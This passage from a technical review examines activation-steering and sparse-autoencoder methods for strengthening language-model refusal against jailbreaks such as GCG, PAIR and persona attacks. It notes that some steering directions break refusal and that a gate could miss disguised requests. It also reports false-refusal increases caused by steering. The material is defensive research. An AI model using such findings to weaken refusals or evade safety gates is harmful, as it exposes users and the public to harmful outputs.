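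The detector was also mediocre in experiments on reducing toxic text, where *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) reports F1 scores of 70% to 73% on three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of targets caught. If both were 73%, the detector would miss 27% of its targets. According to *C-ΔΘ* (2026), the standard implementation checks the condition only while the model reads the prompt, so it cannot correct a mistake once the answer begins.

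For a useful vector, the developer would reverse the gate and steer only prompts that look harmless. Take the compliance vector that Xiong and colleagues built for Llama 3, which raised attack success on plain requests from 2% to 38.5%. If a gate recognised 90% of harmful requests and missed the rest at random, attack success would be

$$0.9 \times 2\% + 0.1 \times 38.5\% \approx 5.7\%.$$

That would be a large improvement. But Goyal and Daumé found that harmful requests disguised with a jailbreak prompt lie close to harmless ones in activation space, so the gate would tend to miss the requests that the model is already least likely to refuse. An attacker who rewrites a prompt until it works would also, in effect, be searching for prompts that the gate misses.

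A safer design would define the condition by what the developer wants to steer, rather than by harm. Lee and colleagues restricted a model to one subject, such as health, by making it refuse any prompt that did not match that subject. The restriction also worked on requests involving gambling, financial advice, privacy violations and malware, which were absent from the training data. A developer could likewise apply a JSON vector only to requests that resemble data extraction. Most harmful requests that nobody had anticipated would then go unsteered because they don't match. However, the restriction worked best for subjects that differ clearly from others, and a request for a scam email could still meet a condition meant for marketing copy.

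### A transformation that leaves harmless activations alone

A gate gives every steered prompt the same push. Sheng and colleagues replaced the fixed vector with a matrix $\Delta$ that computes a separate push for each activation:

$$h' = h + \lambda \Delta h.$$

The change in activations, $\Delta h$, should be zero for harmless prompts and equal to a refusal vector $r$ for harmful ones. The vector $r$ is the mean activation on harmful prompts that the model refused minus the mean activation on harmful prompts that it answered.

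To meet the first requirement, write the activations of many harmless prompts as the columns of a matrix $H_b$. The condition $\Delta H_b = 0$ means that every row of $\Delta$ is at right angles to every harmless activation. The vectors with this property form the null space of $H_b$ (strictly, its left null space). The team finds them through the eigenvectors of $H_b H_b^{\top}$, since a unit eigenvector $u$ with eigenvalue $\sigma$ satisfies

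$$\lVert H_b^{\top} u \rVert^2 = u^{\top} H_b H_b^{\top} u = \sigma.$$

If $\sigma$ is zero, $u$ is at right angles to every harmless activation. With these eigenvectors as the columns of $\hat U$, the projection onto the null space is $P = \hat U \hat U^{\top}$, and $P H_b = 0$. Setting $\Delta = \tilde\Delta P$ then gives

$$\Delta H_b = \tilde\Delta\,(P H_b) = 0$$

for any matrix $\tilde\Delta$. The second requirement can therefore determine $\tilde\Delta$. The team fits it by regularised least squares, so that $\tilde\Delta P h$ comes close to $r$ for the harmful prompts in the training data.

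A two-dimensional example with invented numbers shows the effect. Suppose the harmless activations are $(2, 1)$ and $(4, 2)$. Then

$$H_b H_b^{\top} = \begin{pmatrix} 20 & 10 \\ 10 & 5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad u = \frac{1}{\sqrt 5}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad P = \frac{1}{5}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -2 \\ -2 & 4 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Let the harmful activation be $(1, 3)$ and the refusal vector $r = (5, 0)$. Without regularisation, the fit gives

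$$\Delta = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 2 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Delta\begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Delta\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 3 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 5 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Steering leaves both harmless activations unchanged at any strength and adds the full refusal vector to the harmful one. But only activations on the line through the two harmless examples are guaranteed to stay unchanged. For a new harmless prompt at $(1, 2)$, steering would add $(3, 0)$, or 60% of the refusal vector.

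In a real model, steering moves even the training examples a little. For Llama 3.1 8B, the team used more than 14,000 harmless prompts in a space of 4,096 dimensions. With that many prompts, few eigenvalues are likely to be exactly zero, so the team treats the smallest 60% as zero. For harmless test prompts, the protected 40% of dimensions contained 95.9% to 99.3% of an activation's squared length, depending on the layer. The unprotected part is therefore about 8% to 20% of the activation's length.

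The team tested seven jailbreak attacks on 100 harmful questions and excluded those attacks from the training data. The utility score averages four tests: answering harmless questions that sound dangerous, following general instructions, and two sets of maths problems. The refusal figures are plain averages over the seven attacks. (The averages printed in the paper for Llama don't match its own columns.)

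| Model and method | Jailbreaks refused | Utility score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, unsteered | 49% | 67.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, conditional steering | 83% | 30.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, AlphaSteer | 93% | 67.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, unsteered | 21% | 77.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, conditional steering | 67% | 30.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, AlphaSteer | 97% | 75.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B, unsteered | 25% | 63.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B, conditional steering | 73% | 25.3 |
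| Gemma 2 9B, AlphaSteer | 98% | 62.4 |

Adding $r$ to every prompt made the models refuse at least 99% of the jailbreaks, but it cut their utility scores to between 2.4 and 29.1. AlphaSteer kept most of the safety with almost no loss of utility. When an attacker with full access to the steered Llama model ran 200 steps of GCG, the model still refused 95.5% of the time, compared with 57.5% without steering.

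Some of AlphaSteer's measured gain depends on the judge. GPT-4o, the main judge, counted only explicit refusals as successes. On one attack, which hides requests in a cipher, it scored the unsteered Llama at 0%, while the safety classifier Llama Guard 3 rated all the answers safe. With Llama Guard 3 as the judge, AlphaSteer raises Llama's score from 71% to 99%.

### Attacks outside the training data

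Sheng and colleagues excluded the tested attacks from their training data but included 1,000 prompts from another jailbreak collection. In *Steering Beyond the Support*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested AlphaSteer on Mistral 7B with narrower training data and scored the harmfulness of the answers from 0 to 100. Under the PAIR attack, the unsteered model scored 62.9. AlphaSteer reduced this to 38.5 when trained on GCG alone and to 35.7 with two other attacks added. The score fell to 7.8 only when the training data covered all six tested attacks, including PAIR.

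Chen and colleagues attribute such failures partly to the limited training data and partly to the limits of linear steering, which cannot apply very different corrections in different regions of activation space. Their alternative trains a small neural network $f$ that gives every activation a height. Steering moves the activation uphill in several small steps of size $\eta$:

$$h^{(k+1)} = h^{(k)} + \eta\, \nabla f\big(h^{(k)}\big).$$

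If $f$ were the quadratic function $\tfrac12 h^{\top} A h$ with a symmetric matrix $A$, its gradient would be $Ah$, so each step would be linear in $h$, as in AlphaSteer. A neural network can instead be flat in one region and steep in another, with a gradient that points in a different direction at each point. Training makes $f$ high at activations that lead to refusal, flat around harmless activations so that steering barely moves them, and steep around jailbroken ones.

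The training data contains no jailbreak prompts. Instead, the team simulates jailbroken activations by taking the activations from harmful requests that the model refuses and adding directions learned to cause large, consistent changes in a later layer. During training, the team searches for the simulated activations that the current $f$ corrects worst and trains $f$ on those.

These simulations are also evidence about how easily steering breaks refusal. Of 512 directions learned for each model, an average of 148 produced a successful jailbreak on a given harmful prompt in Llama 3 8B, 185 in Qwen2.5 7B and 267 in Mistral 7B. These rates of 29% to 52% compare with the 4.6% that Korznikov and colleagues measured for random vectors and SAE features in Llama 3.1. The steering strengths may not be comparable, and when a model is refusing, the largest consistent change it can make may well be to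 stop refusing. Still, the result suggests that we should be more suspicious of directions with strong effects on later layers than of random ones.

Averaged over six attacks, the method reduced harmfulness scores from 14.9 to 4.0 on Llama, from 59.7 to 5.3 on Mistral and from 33.3 to 4.5 on Qwen. AlphaSteer scored 5.4, 5.9 and 4.5 on the same models. At least on Mistral, AlphaSteer was trained on all six attacks, while the new method scored slightly better there without training on any of them. An attacker who knew $f$ and optimised against the steered Mistral model raised the GCG score from 7.1 to 15.5, still far below the unsteered model's 63.3.

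Steering made the models refuse more harmless requests near the boundary with harmful ones. On OR-Bench, a set of harmless questions that models tend to refuse, the false refusal rate rose from 7.4% to 16.6% on Llama, from 1.7% to 20.7% on Mistral and from 4.6% to 23.3% on Qwen. AlphaSteer's rates were higher, at 24% to 26%.

The simulated jailbreaks, which cover more of the activation space, probably contribute at least as much to the improvement as the curved surface does. Nonlinearity alone does not explain the improvement. When Sheng and colleagues replaced AlphaSteer's linear fit with a small neural network, Llama's utility score fell from 67.3 to 56.1 and safety hardly changed. They suspect that the network overfitted.

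### A floor on one component

Activation capping controls how far an activation may move along one direction. In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), researchers in the MATS and Anthropic Fellows programmes describe a direction that separates a model's default assistant persona from other characters it can play. With $v$ for this direction at length 1 and $\tau$ for the threshold, the rule is

$$h \leftarrow h - v\,\min\big(h \cdot v - \tau,\; 0\big).$$

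Suppose $\tau = 4$. An activation with a component of 6 along the axis does not change, because the minimum is zero. If the component is 1, the minimum is −3, so the rule adds $3v$ and raises the component to 4.

To set the threshold, the team measured this component in 912,000 responses, some from the default assistant and some from the model playing other characters. The 25th percentile gave the best balance of safety and ability. It is also close to the average for ordinary assistant responses, so the cap affects normal activations as well as abnormal ones. If those responses are spread evenly around their average, about half fall below the threshold and are steered.

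The team capped eight layers of Qwen 3 32B and 16 layers of Llama 3.3 70B, at every token. The main test used 1,100 jailbreaks that tell the model to adopt a persona willing to help with harm. Capping reduced harmful responses by nearly 60% without lowering performance on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence. Without capping, these jailbreaks succeeded 65.3% to 88.5% of the time in the team's three models, so roughly a quarter to a third would still work after a 60% reduction. The true reduction may also be slightly smaller, because the team chose the layers and threshold using the same kinds of test.

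Capping also helped with failures that refusal tests don't measure. In one long conversation, a simulated user came to believe that Qwen was conscious and mentioned that their family was worried. The uncapped model called the user a pioneer, while the capped one hedged and encouraged healthier behaviour. This evidence comes from individual cases. Position on the axis also predicts harm only moderately. For example, the model moves about equally far from the assistant when it plays an angel as when it plays a demon, but it gives more harmful answers as the demon.

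A developer could add a useful vector and then apply the cap as a safeguard. Nobody appears to have tested this, and there is reason to expect mixed results. If the vector gives the model a vivid character, the cap would undo part of that effect. The cap's threshold may also be wrong for a steered model. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) reports that thresholds calibrated on English do not transfer to other languages, so an English threshold may not suit a vector that makes a model answer in Portuguese.

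Putting the floor on the refusal direction instead would not avoid the dilution problem. In the earlier invented example, the model stopped refusing even though its refusal component was still 3, so a floor of 3 would change nothing. A higher floor applied to every prompt would make the model refuse harmless requests.

Limiting how far the useful vector moves an activation is not enough to preserve refusal either. The JSON vector of Xiong and colleagues had such a limit built in but still weakened refusal.

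### Holding harmful requests fixed instead

The null-space method could in principle protect refusal directly. The developer would swap the two sets of prompts and fit a matrix with

$$\Delta H_m = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \Delta h \approx v \ \text{ for harmless } h,$$

where $H_m$ contains activations from harmful requests and $v$ is the useful vector. No published test of this has come to light, though one may exist. A later extension to models that read images, *Principled Steering via Null-space Projection for Jailbreak Defense in Vision-Language Models* (2026), also holds harmless activations fixed. Lee and colleagues came somewhat closer by subtracting a refusal vector only for chosen kinds of prompt, but they measured refusals by subject, on prompts without jailbreaks. Xiong and colleagues leave steering that preserves robustness to future work.

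The algebra does show what would happen to unfamiliar harmful requests. Split an activation into a part $h_{\parallel}$ within the space spanned by the known harmful activations and a part $h_{\perp}$ at right angles to it. Since $\Delta$ cancels the first part,

$$\Delta h = \Delta h_{\parallel} + \Delta h_{\perp} = \Delta h_{\perp}.$$

A harmful request escapes steering only to the extent that the training data covers it. In the two-dimensional example, suppose that $(2, 1)$ and $(4, 2)$ are now harmful, $(1, 3)$ is harmless and $(5, 0)$ is the JSON vector. The same matrix adds nothing to the two harmful requests, but a new harmful request at $(1, 2)$ receives 60% of the JSON vector. A jailbroken request close to $(1, 3)$ would receive nearly all of it, which might remove whatever tendency to refuse the model still had.

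AlphaSteer's results suggest how much coverage matters. When Sheng and colleagues cut the harmless training prompts from about 14,000 to 3,000, Llama's utility score fell from 67.3 to 52.9, while the model refused at least as many jailbreaks as before. If the harmless and harmful sets were swapped, a similar shortage of harmful prompts would reduce refusals instead of utility. It would also be harder to avoid, because the team had only 2,000 harmful prompts and attackers, unlike ordinary users, look for gaps in coverage.

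Protecting more of the activation space would help, but it would leave less of it for steering the useful trait. With 90% of Llama's dimensions protected instead of 40%, AlphaSteer's utility score hardly changed, but the share of jailbreaks refused fell from 93% to 82%. The swapped version would presumably lose some of its steering effect too. It would also need to cover the start of the response, because Xiong and colleagues found that their vectors changed the model's predictions most in the first few tokens there, whereas AlphaSteer is fitted to the last token of each prompt.

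The simulated jailbreaks of Chen and colleagues might fill some of the gaps. A developer could generate activations that lead to harmful answers and require the useful vector to be zero on them, as well as on known harmful requests. The developer could then test the method using the design of the same team's Mistral experiment, fitting it on some families of attack and checking whether the steered model refuses the held-out families as often as the unsteered one does.

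## Sparse-autoencoder features used to strengthen safety

Korznikov and colleagues found that SAE features with harmless labels can weaken refusal. Other teams have steered with SAE features to make models refuse harmful requests more often. Their results are also relevant to whether a feature can be steered without changing other behaviour. If a developer could amplify a refusal feature and change nothing else, it would be more plausible that amplifying a "Portuguese" feature changes only the language.

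An early attempt in 2024 strengthened refusal but made the model much worse at school maths. Later methods do less damage, but simpler defences, such as a safety reminder in the prompt, often work about as well.

### Amplifying one refusal feature

O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained an SAE with 24,576 features on Phi-3 Mini, a small open-weight model from Microsoft. They used the sixth layer because the SAE had a much lower training loss there than at other layers, though a lower loss doesn't mean that steering works best at that layer.

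To find candidate features, the researchers asked the model for a manual on making a firebomb and recorded the features that were active on at least two tokens of its refusal. This gave fewer than 100 candidates. They then amplified candidates while the model responded to a sample of 250 prompts, and counted the refusals. At least five features made the model refuse more often, and the researchers chose the one with the strongest and most consistent effect.

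They steered by clamping, which means holding the feature's activation at a fixed value $c$ for every token. In the earlier notation, where $z_j$ is the feature's activation and $d_j$ its direction, this gives

$$h' = h + (c - z_j)\,d_j.$$

As with the JSON vector of Xiong and colleagues, the push depends on how much of the feature is already present.

The table compares two clamp values with a system prompt that tells the model to consider safety before answering. Crescendo is an attack that builds up over several turns of conversation.

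| | Unsteered | Clamped at 10 | Clamped at 12 | Safety prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused (WildGuard) | 58.3% | 90.7% | 96.0% | 69.5% |
| Crescendo attack success | 55.9% | 42.7% | 32.6% | 29.4% |
| Harmless requests refused (WildGuard) | 6.0% | 40.6% | 68.4% | 18.1% |
| MMLU | 68.8% | 58.6% | 36.0% | 68.0% |
| TruthfulQA | 65.0% | 60.1% | 53.8% | 67.2% |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 82.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% | 83.5% |

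Clamping at 12 raised refusals of harmful requests by 38 percentage points, but refusals of harmless ones by 62. The safety prompt was slightly better against Crescendo and had almost no effect on the ability tests. However, it also raised false refusals on XSTest from 21.6% to 55.2%, more than either clamp did.

O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals in the steered model's benchmark answers, so refusals do not explain its poor maths score. The model gave more wrong answers in every broad category of MMLU and had become strongly biased towards option C.

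O'Brien and colleagues then amplified a feature that makes the model talk about Western philosophy. In some tests this did even more damage than amplifying the refusal feature, and the steered model claimed that Alan Turing had created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. They conclude that the losses come from feature steering in general rather than from a conflict between safety and ability. This fits the idea that any large change to a model's activations disrupts it, but two features from one SAE are weak evidence for a general rule.

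A repeat of the experiment on Llama 3.1 8B gave a similar trade-off. Refusals of harmful WildGuard requests rose from 59.8% to 80.0%, while MMLU scores fell from 68.0% to 59.1% and GSM8K scores from 78.9% to 60.7%. The paper also reports that false refusals on XSTest rose from 8% to 60.65%, but the second figure is probably a copying error, because it matches the steered model's GSM8K score to two decimal places.

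### Selecting features by what a jailbreak changes

O'Brien and colleagues found their feature in a single refusal. Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026) instead looked for features that change when an attacker wraps a harmful request in a jailbreak. They describe their method, Context-Conditioned Delta Steering (CC-Delta), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, an ICML workshop paper.

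It needs pairs of prompts: a harmful request by itself, and a jailbreak that contains the same request word for word. The team runs both through the model and compares the SAE features on the shared tokens only, ignoring the text around them. If $z_t$ is the vector of feature activations on token $t$ of the plain request, $\tilde z_t$ the same for the jailbreak, and $T$ the number of shared tokens, the difference for one pair is

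$$\delta = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} z_t - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \tilde z_t.$$

A feature that averages 4 on the plain request and 1 inside the jailbreak has a difference of 3. The next steps decide which differences to trust:

- The team drops features that change in more than 95% of pairs, because these probably respond to the jailbreak's formatting.
- A statistical test (Wilcoxon's signed-rank test, corrected for the tens of thousands of features tested) keeps only features that shift consistently in one direction.
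- The remaining features are ranked by their median shift divided by its standard deviation, and the developer picks the top $n$.

Steering then adds back what the jailbreak took away. With $S$ for the selected features and $\bar\delta_j$ for the average difference of feature $j$,

$$h' = h + \alpha \sum_{j \in S} \bar\delta_j\, d_j.$$

The sum is the same for every token, so the developer can compute it once and add it like any other steering vector, without running the SAE. Steering in "SAE space" and steering in ordinary activation space therefore differ only in how the developer chooses a fixed vector. With the SAE, the developer can discard most of the difference between the two prompts and keep the parts that look relevant.

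Assogba and colleagues tested four open-weight models with 2 to 9 billion parameters on thirteen attacks. They selected features using 2,020 pairs from only five of these attacks, all fixed templates. Seven of the other eight attacks were also fixed in advance, and six of those seven reword the request. The remaining attack, PAIR, is adaptive.

The safety score is 100 minus the average harmfulness of the answers. Utility is the average of MMLU, IFEval (an instruction-following test) and text fluency. The table lists safety, then utility, at the setting that gave the highest safety score without lowering any of the three utility measures by more than 10 points. The ordinary vector is the average activation difference between plain and jailbroken prompts. The reminder is an instruction to behave responsibly, placed before the user's prompt.

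| Model | Unsteered | Ordinary vector | CC-Delta | Reminder in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 53.9 / 74.2 | 60.4 / 70.5 | 63.3 / 70.7 | 60.1 / 74.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 56.2 / 84.4 | 70.1 / 80.7 | 70.5 / 80.5 | 63.8 / 84.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.5 / 84.2 | 67.4 / 84.2 | 74.1 / 80.3 | 77.3 / 84.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 53.3 / 84.7 | 57.3 / 80.8 | 70.4 / 79.5 | 64.1 / 85.1 |

At this setting, CC-Delta clearly beats ordinary steering on Llama and Qwen, but the two methods are nearly tied on the larger Gemma, where the ordinary vector did better on the attacks used for training. The abstract's claim that CC-Delta "clearly outperforms" ordinary steering on all four models therefore does not hold here. CC-Delta's advantage is clearer on unfamiliar attacks, where it beat the ordinary vector on every model.

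Part of the gap may come from how the settings were searched. CC-Delta lets you adjust both the number of features and the strength, while the ordinary vector has only strength. On Llama, the ordinary vector went from having almost no effect to doing severe damage, with little in between. A finer search over strengths might have found a better compromise.

On Llama, the reminder made the model safer than CC-Delta did, without reducing utility. On Qwen, a fine-tuning method called latent adversarial training scored 79.5 for safety and 83.1 for utility, better than CC-Delta on both. Steering can still be useful because a developer can adjust its strength at any time and could combine it with a reminder.

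### What the extra safety costs

Steering that reduced utility only slightly gave little protection against PAIR. The table shows safety scores when the loss on any utility measure is limited to 10 or 25 points. The last column is for OpenAI's moderation filter, applied to the incoming prompts.

| Model | Unsteered | Ordinary, 10 | CC-Delta, 10 | Ordinary, 25 | CC-Delta, 25 | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
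| Gemma 2 2B | 22.0 | 24.4 | 29.6 | 48.4 | 67.5 | 39.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 19.4 | 21.8 | 25.2 | 22.4 | 34.1 | 38.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.3 | 18.3 | 32.0 | 18.3 | 66.7 | 36.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 17.3 | 21.1 | 36.4 | 27.5 | 62.9 | 39.4 |

At the looser limit, CC-Delta performs far better than the ordinary vector and, except on the larger Gemma, far better than the filter, but it lowers average utility by 8 to 13 points. At the stricter limit, the filter performs best on all four models. However, Assogba and colleagues gave the filter the unsteered model's utility score, so they did not count any harmless prompts it would have blocked.

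CC-Delta mainly reduced the model's ability to follow instructions. At the 10-point limit, it lowered IFEval scores by 7 to 9 points on the first twelve attacks' settings and MMLU scores by less than 3. False refusals were less of a problem than in the experiments on Phi-3 Mini. On about 16,000 harmless prompts from OR-Bench, the model's tendency to answer fell more slowly than its IFEval score as safety rose.

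With no limit on how much it could damage the model, CC-Delta raised Llama's safety score to 99.3. Fluency fell to zero, on a scale where an unsteered model scores close to 100, so the answers were safe because they were incomprehensible. The model still scored 64.4% on MMLU, down from 68.2%, an extreme case of damage that MMLU doesn't detect.

On Llama, removing either part of the selection procedure worsened the trade-off between safety and usefulness, whether the team compared whole prompts instead of shared tokens or ranked features by raw size without the statistical test. Removing both parts made the model safe but nearly useless. The ordinary vector stopped improving safety when the team compared only shared tokens.

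### Choosing features by their predicted effect

CC-Delta picks features that change when a jailbreak is present, but amplifying those features may not restore safety. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (Morise, 2026) tries to predict the effect of adding each feature.

The method, DESSIRT, starts with two sets of answers to harmful prompts. Set $A$ contains harmful answers and set $B$ safe ones. For each SAE feature $i$, it records the probability that the feature is active in each set, $p_{A,i}$ and $p_{B,i}$. The difference between the sets is measured by the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

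$$j_i(A,B) = H\!\left(\frac{p_{A,i}+p_{B,i}}{2}\right) - \frac{H(p_{A,i}) + H(p_{B,i})}{2},$$

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

This is how much you learn about which set an answer came from by checking whether the feature is active. If the feature is equally likely to be active in both sets, you learn nothing. If the probabilities are 0.1 in one set and 0.5 in the other, you learn about 0.15 bits of the one bit needed to identify the set with certainty.

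Let $Y$ be the pattern of active features after steering, and let $J$ be the sum of these divergences over all features. The aim is to make $J(A,Y) - J(B,Y)$ as large as possible, so that the steered model looks less like the harmful answers and more like the safe ones. Morise estimates how a small push $v$ changes each probability from the SAE's own weights. If $w_i$ is the row of the encoder that detects feature $i$, the change is roughly proportional to

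$$p_i(1-p_i)\,(w_i \cdot v).$$

A feature that is active about half the time is easy to move, while one that is almost always on or off hardly changes. Adding up the effects gives a single target direction. The algorithm then chooses features one at a time so that a combination of their directions matches the target as closely as possible.

This method can select a feature that is equally common in harmful and safe answers, if adding its direction moves other features the right way. A method that only compares averages would miss such a feature. But the prediction covers only small pushes and the SAE at one layer, so it doesn't directly predict what later layers will do or whether the model will refuse.

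For the safety test, Morise trained an SAE on Llama 3.1 8B and built the two sets from 3,958 harmful prompts. A less restricted model wrote two harmful and two safe answers to each prompt. The steering vector combined ten features. A language-model judge scored answers to 100 jailbreak prompts from 0 to 5 on eleven aspects of safety. Harmlessness rose from 4.47 to 4.86 and legal compliance from 4.51 to 4.89, while privacy did not change. The other steering vectors in the comparison scored between 4.65 and 4.79 for harmlessness.

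These are modest gains on a small test, and the unsteered model's high scores left little room for larger ones. The same judge model had selected the training answers, so the vector may partly reflect what that judge rates as safe.

The evidence on the model's general ability is much weaker. Morise measured only fluency, which rose from 4.76 to 4.99. More frequent refusals could explain the rise, because a short refusal is easy to write well. Without tests of knowledge, reasoning or responses to harmless requests, we cannot tell whether DESSIRT avoids the damage that O'Brien and colleagues found.

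### Do SAE features steer better than simple baselines?

The safety experiments belong to a longer argument about whether SAEs are useful for steering at all. In January 2025, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared many ways of making Gemma 2 models write about a given concept. They took 500 concepts for each of four combinations of model and layer, using the SAE features' own labels as the list of concepts. A judge gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean,

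$$\frac{3}{1/s_1 + 1/s_2 + 1/s_3},$$

which counts as zero if any score is zero. An answer that is fluent and full of the concept but ignores the question therefore gets nothing.

Prompting did best, followed by fine-tuning. SAE features did worse than a simple difference between average activations. The comparison was somewhat uneven because the supervised methods could learn from 144 examples per concept, while the SAE approach depended on an existing feature and its automatic label. But many people hoped to use SAEs this way, so the comparison was a fair test of that use.

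More recent work suggests that poor feature selection caused much of the problem. Arad and colleagues improved results considerably by discarding features with little effect on output, although prompting remained well ahead. In *Steering LLMs?*, which they call a partial rebuttal of AxBench, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) report that SAEs perform nearly as well as LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute, when a supervised procedure selects and labels the features. But Wu and colleagues had ranked prompting above fine-tuning, so SAEs that matched LoRA would probably still do worse than a good prompt.

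Using more features also seems to help. Assogba and colleagues often needed tens or hundreds for strong protection, and they suggest that earlier attempts failed by using only a handful and trusting the labels too much. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* reports better steering after adding features similar to those already selected. In *DSPA*, Wedgwood, Muhamed and colleagues choose features according to the prompt and change only those already active on a token, which improved scores on a test of general chat quality.

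O'Brien and colleagues had already chosen a feature by its measured effect on refusal rather than by its label, so selecting by effect is not enough by itself. However, their search was narrow, and they steered with only one feature. Spreading the steering across many features may disrupt the model less, but nobody has compared the two approaches using the same model, SAE and tests.

An SAE with better sparsity or reconstruction accuracy would not necessarily improve the safety trade-off. Assogba and colleagues tried 13 SAEs at the same layer and found no consistent link between the trade-off and either measure. Jørgensen and Hansen likewise found that high sparsity may not be crucial for steering.

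SAE steering beats a plain instruction on some tasks. Morise also steered models towards seven kinds of question, such as questions about causes or alternatives. On Gemma 2 9B, DESSIRT beat prompting for five of the seven. For questions about the scope of a claim, it succeeded up to 92.5% of the time, against 25.5% for the prompt. The steering figures are the best from a search over many settings. The prompt had no such search, so a more carefully written one might have closed some of the gap.

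### Why this doesn't clear features for style or language

If a future method used features to raise refusal with no loss of ability, it would show that some combination of features can strengthen safety without that trade-off. It would be no evidence about the thousands of features that were not chosen. A developer who wants output in Portuguese or a friendlier tone selects features for that purpose, without checking how they affect refusal.

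Researchers also test for different side effects depending on the goal of steering. Steering toward more refusal could make the model less capable or make it refuse harmless requests, while steering toward a style could make it refuse too little. AxBench doesn't measure refusal, so it can't show whether style steering has this effect.

If anything, the features that CC-Delta selected are a reason for more caution. Among the top 25 for Llama, the first has a label about freedom of speech, which seems relevant to safety, but others have labels about health-conscious drinks, Java classes for input and output, and circular shapes. All 25 were less active on the harmful request when a jailbreak surrounded it, and only six were active there at all. Raising features like these made the model safer, so a developer who suppressed the "health-conscious drinks" feature for reasons unrelated to safety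 might partly reproduce the effect of a jailbreak.

That last step is a conjecture, because the team measured the features' combined effect and did not suppress them one by one. The labels may also be poor, since a feature labelled as being about musicians was active on many passages that mention danger or harm. Morise found a similar mixture. Six of the ten selected features respond mainly to phrases that manage a conversation, such as "Thank you for sharing", and only four respond mainly to dangerous content or to signs of complying or refusing.

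A developer could try adding a safety vector to offset any loss of safety caused by a vector for tone or format. Neither this nor combining a useful vector with activation capping has been tested. Both vectors are fixed, so the model receives only their sum, and Hewitt's experiments show that a sum of vectors can have quite different effects from the vectors alone. The safety vector would also have side effects. CC-Delta's main one is weaker instruction-following, so a developer who used it to protect a model from the effects of a JSON vector might make the model worse at producing JSON.

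## How to test a steering direction before relying on it

Before releasing a model with a JSON vector or a "calm" vector, a developer needs to know how often the steered model will give harmful answers in use. So far, the only good way to find out is to run the steered model and count its harmful answers. Statistics of the vector are a poor substitute. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found, across 50 behaviours, that the separation between a vector's positive and negative examples did not predict even how well the vector produced its intended effect, let alone its side effects.

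### The conditions a test should cover

The test should use the exact vector, layer, tokens and strength planned for the product, along with its sampling settings, system prompt and any gates. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026) takes this approach. It fixes one configuration, as a deployed product would, and checks whether steering works on clean prompts, preserves the model's abilities and holds up under stress, without retuning for each scenario. Developers should also know who made the SAE that a feature comes from. Ahlers, Passon and colleagues (2026) warn in *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders* that a tampered SAE undermines trust in all its features.

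If customers can adjust the steering strength, the developer has to test the whole range they can reach. Finding no safety problems at the highest strength doesn't show that lower strengths are safe, because the text at the highest strength may be incoherent. The developer also has to test both adding and subtracting the vector. A slider that runs from "more formal" to "less formal" adds it at one end and subtracts it at the other, and these can have opposite effects on refusal.

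The test prompts should include harmful requests both with and without jailbreaks, since Goyal and Daumé found steering vectors that passed on plain requests but failed under jailbreaks. Attacks that search for a working prompt should be run against the steered model, since prompts found on the unsteered model are not a substitute. The test should also include harmless requests that sound dangerous, to measure false refusals.

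Testing these conditions in combination requires many answers. Li and colleagues used seven multipliers (including zero) and three kinds of harmful prompt, with 100 requests each, for a total of 2,100 answers for a single vector at a single layer.

### The failure rate and the change in it

Whether to release a model depends mainly on its absolute rate of harmful answers under steering. The change from the unsteered rate shows whether the vector caused the failures and whether repairing it would help. If steering raises one model's rate from 0% to 3% and another's from 30% to 31%, the first vector did more damage, but the second model is far more dangerous.

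To measure the change, the developer should run the same prompts with and without steering. Let $b$ be the number of prompts that draw a harmful answer only with steering, and $c$ the number that do so only without it. For $n$ independent prompts, the estimated change and its standard error are

$$\hat\Delta = \frac{b - c}{n}, \qquad \mathrm{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\,b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}\,}.$$

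With 100 prompts, $b = 4$ and $c = 1$, the change is 3 percentage points with a standard error of 2.2, so it could easily be due to chance. With 1,000 prompts and the same proportions, the standard error falls to 0.7 points, so the increase is clear.

Showing that a vector does almost no harm takes more prompts than showing that it does a lot. If steering changes the outcome on 5% of prompts, equally often in each direction, a developer needs about 3,100 prompts to have an 80% chance of ruling out a one-percentage-point increase in harmful outcomes at 95% confidence.

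If the product samples its tokens at random, the rate per answer also understates the risk from a user who repeats a request. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of succeeding, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is about 9.6%.

### How many prompts a clean result needs

If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent prompts is $(1-p)^n$. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the rate at which this chance drops to 5%:

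$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The formula gives the limits mentioned earlier, about 3% for 100 clean results and 0.1% for 3,000. They rise quickly if the test finds even a few failures:

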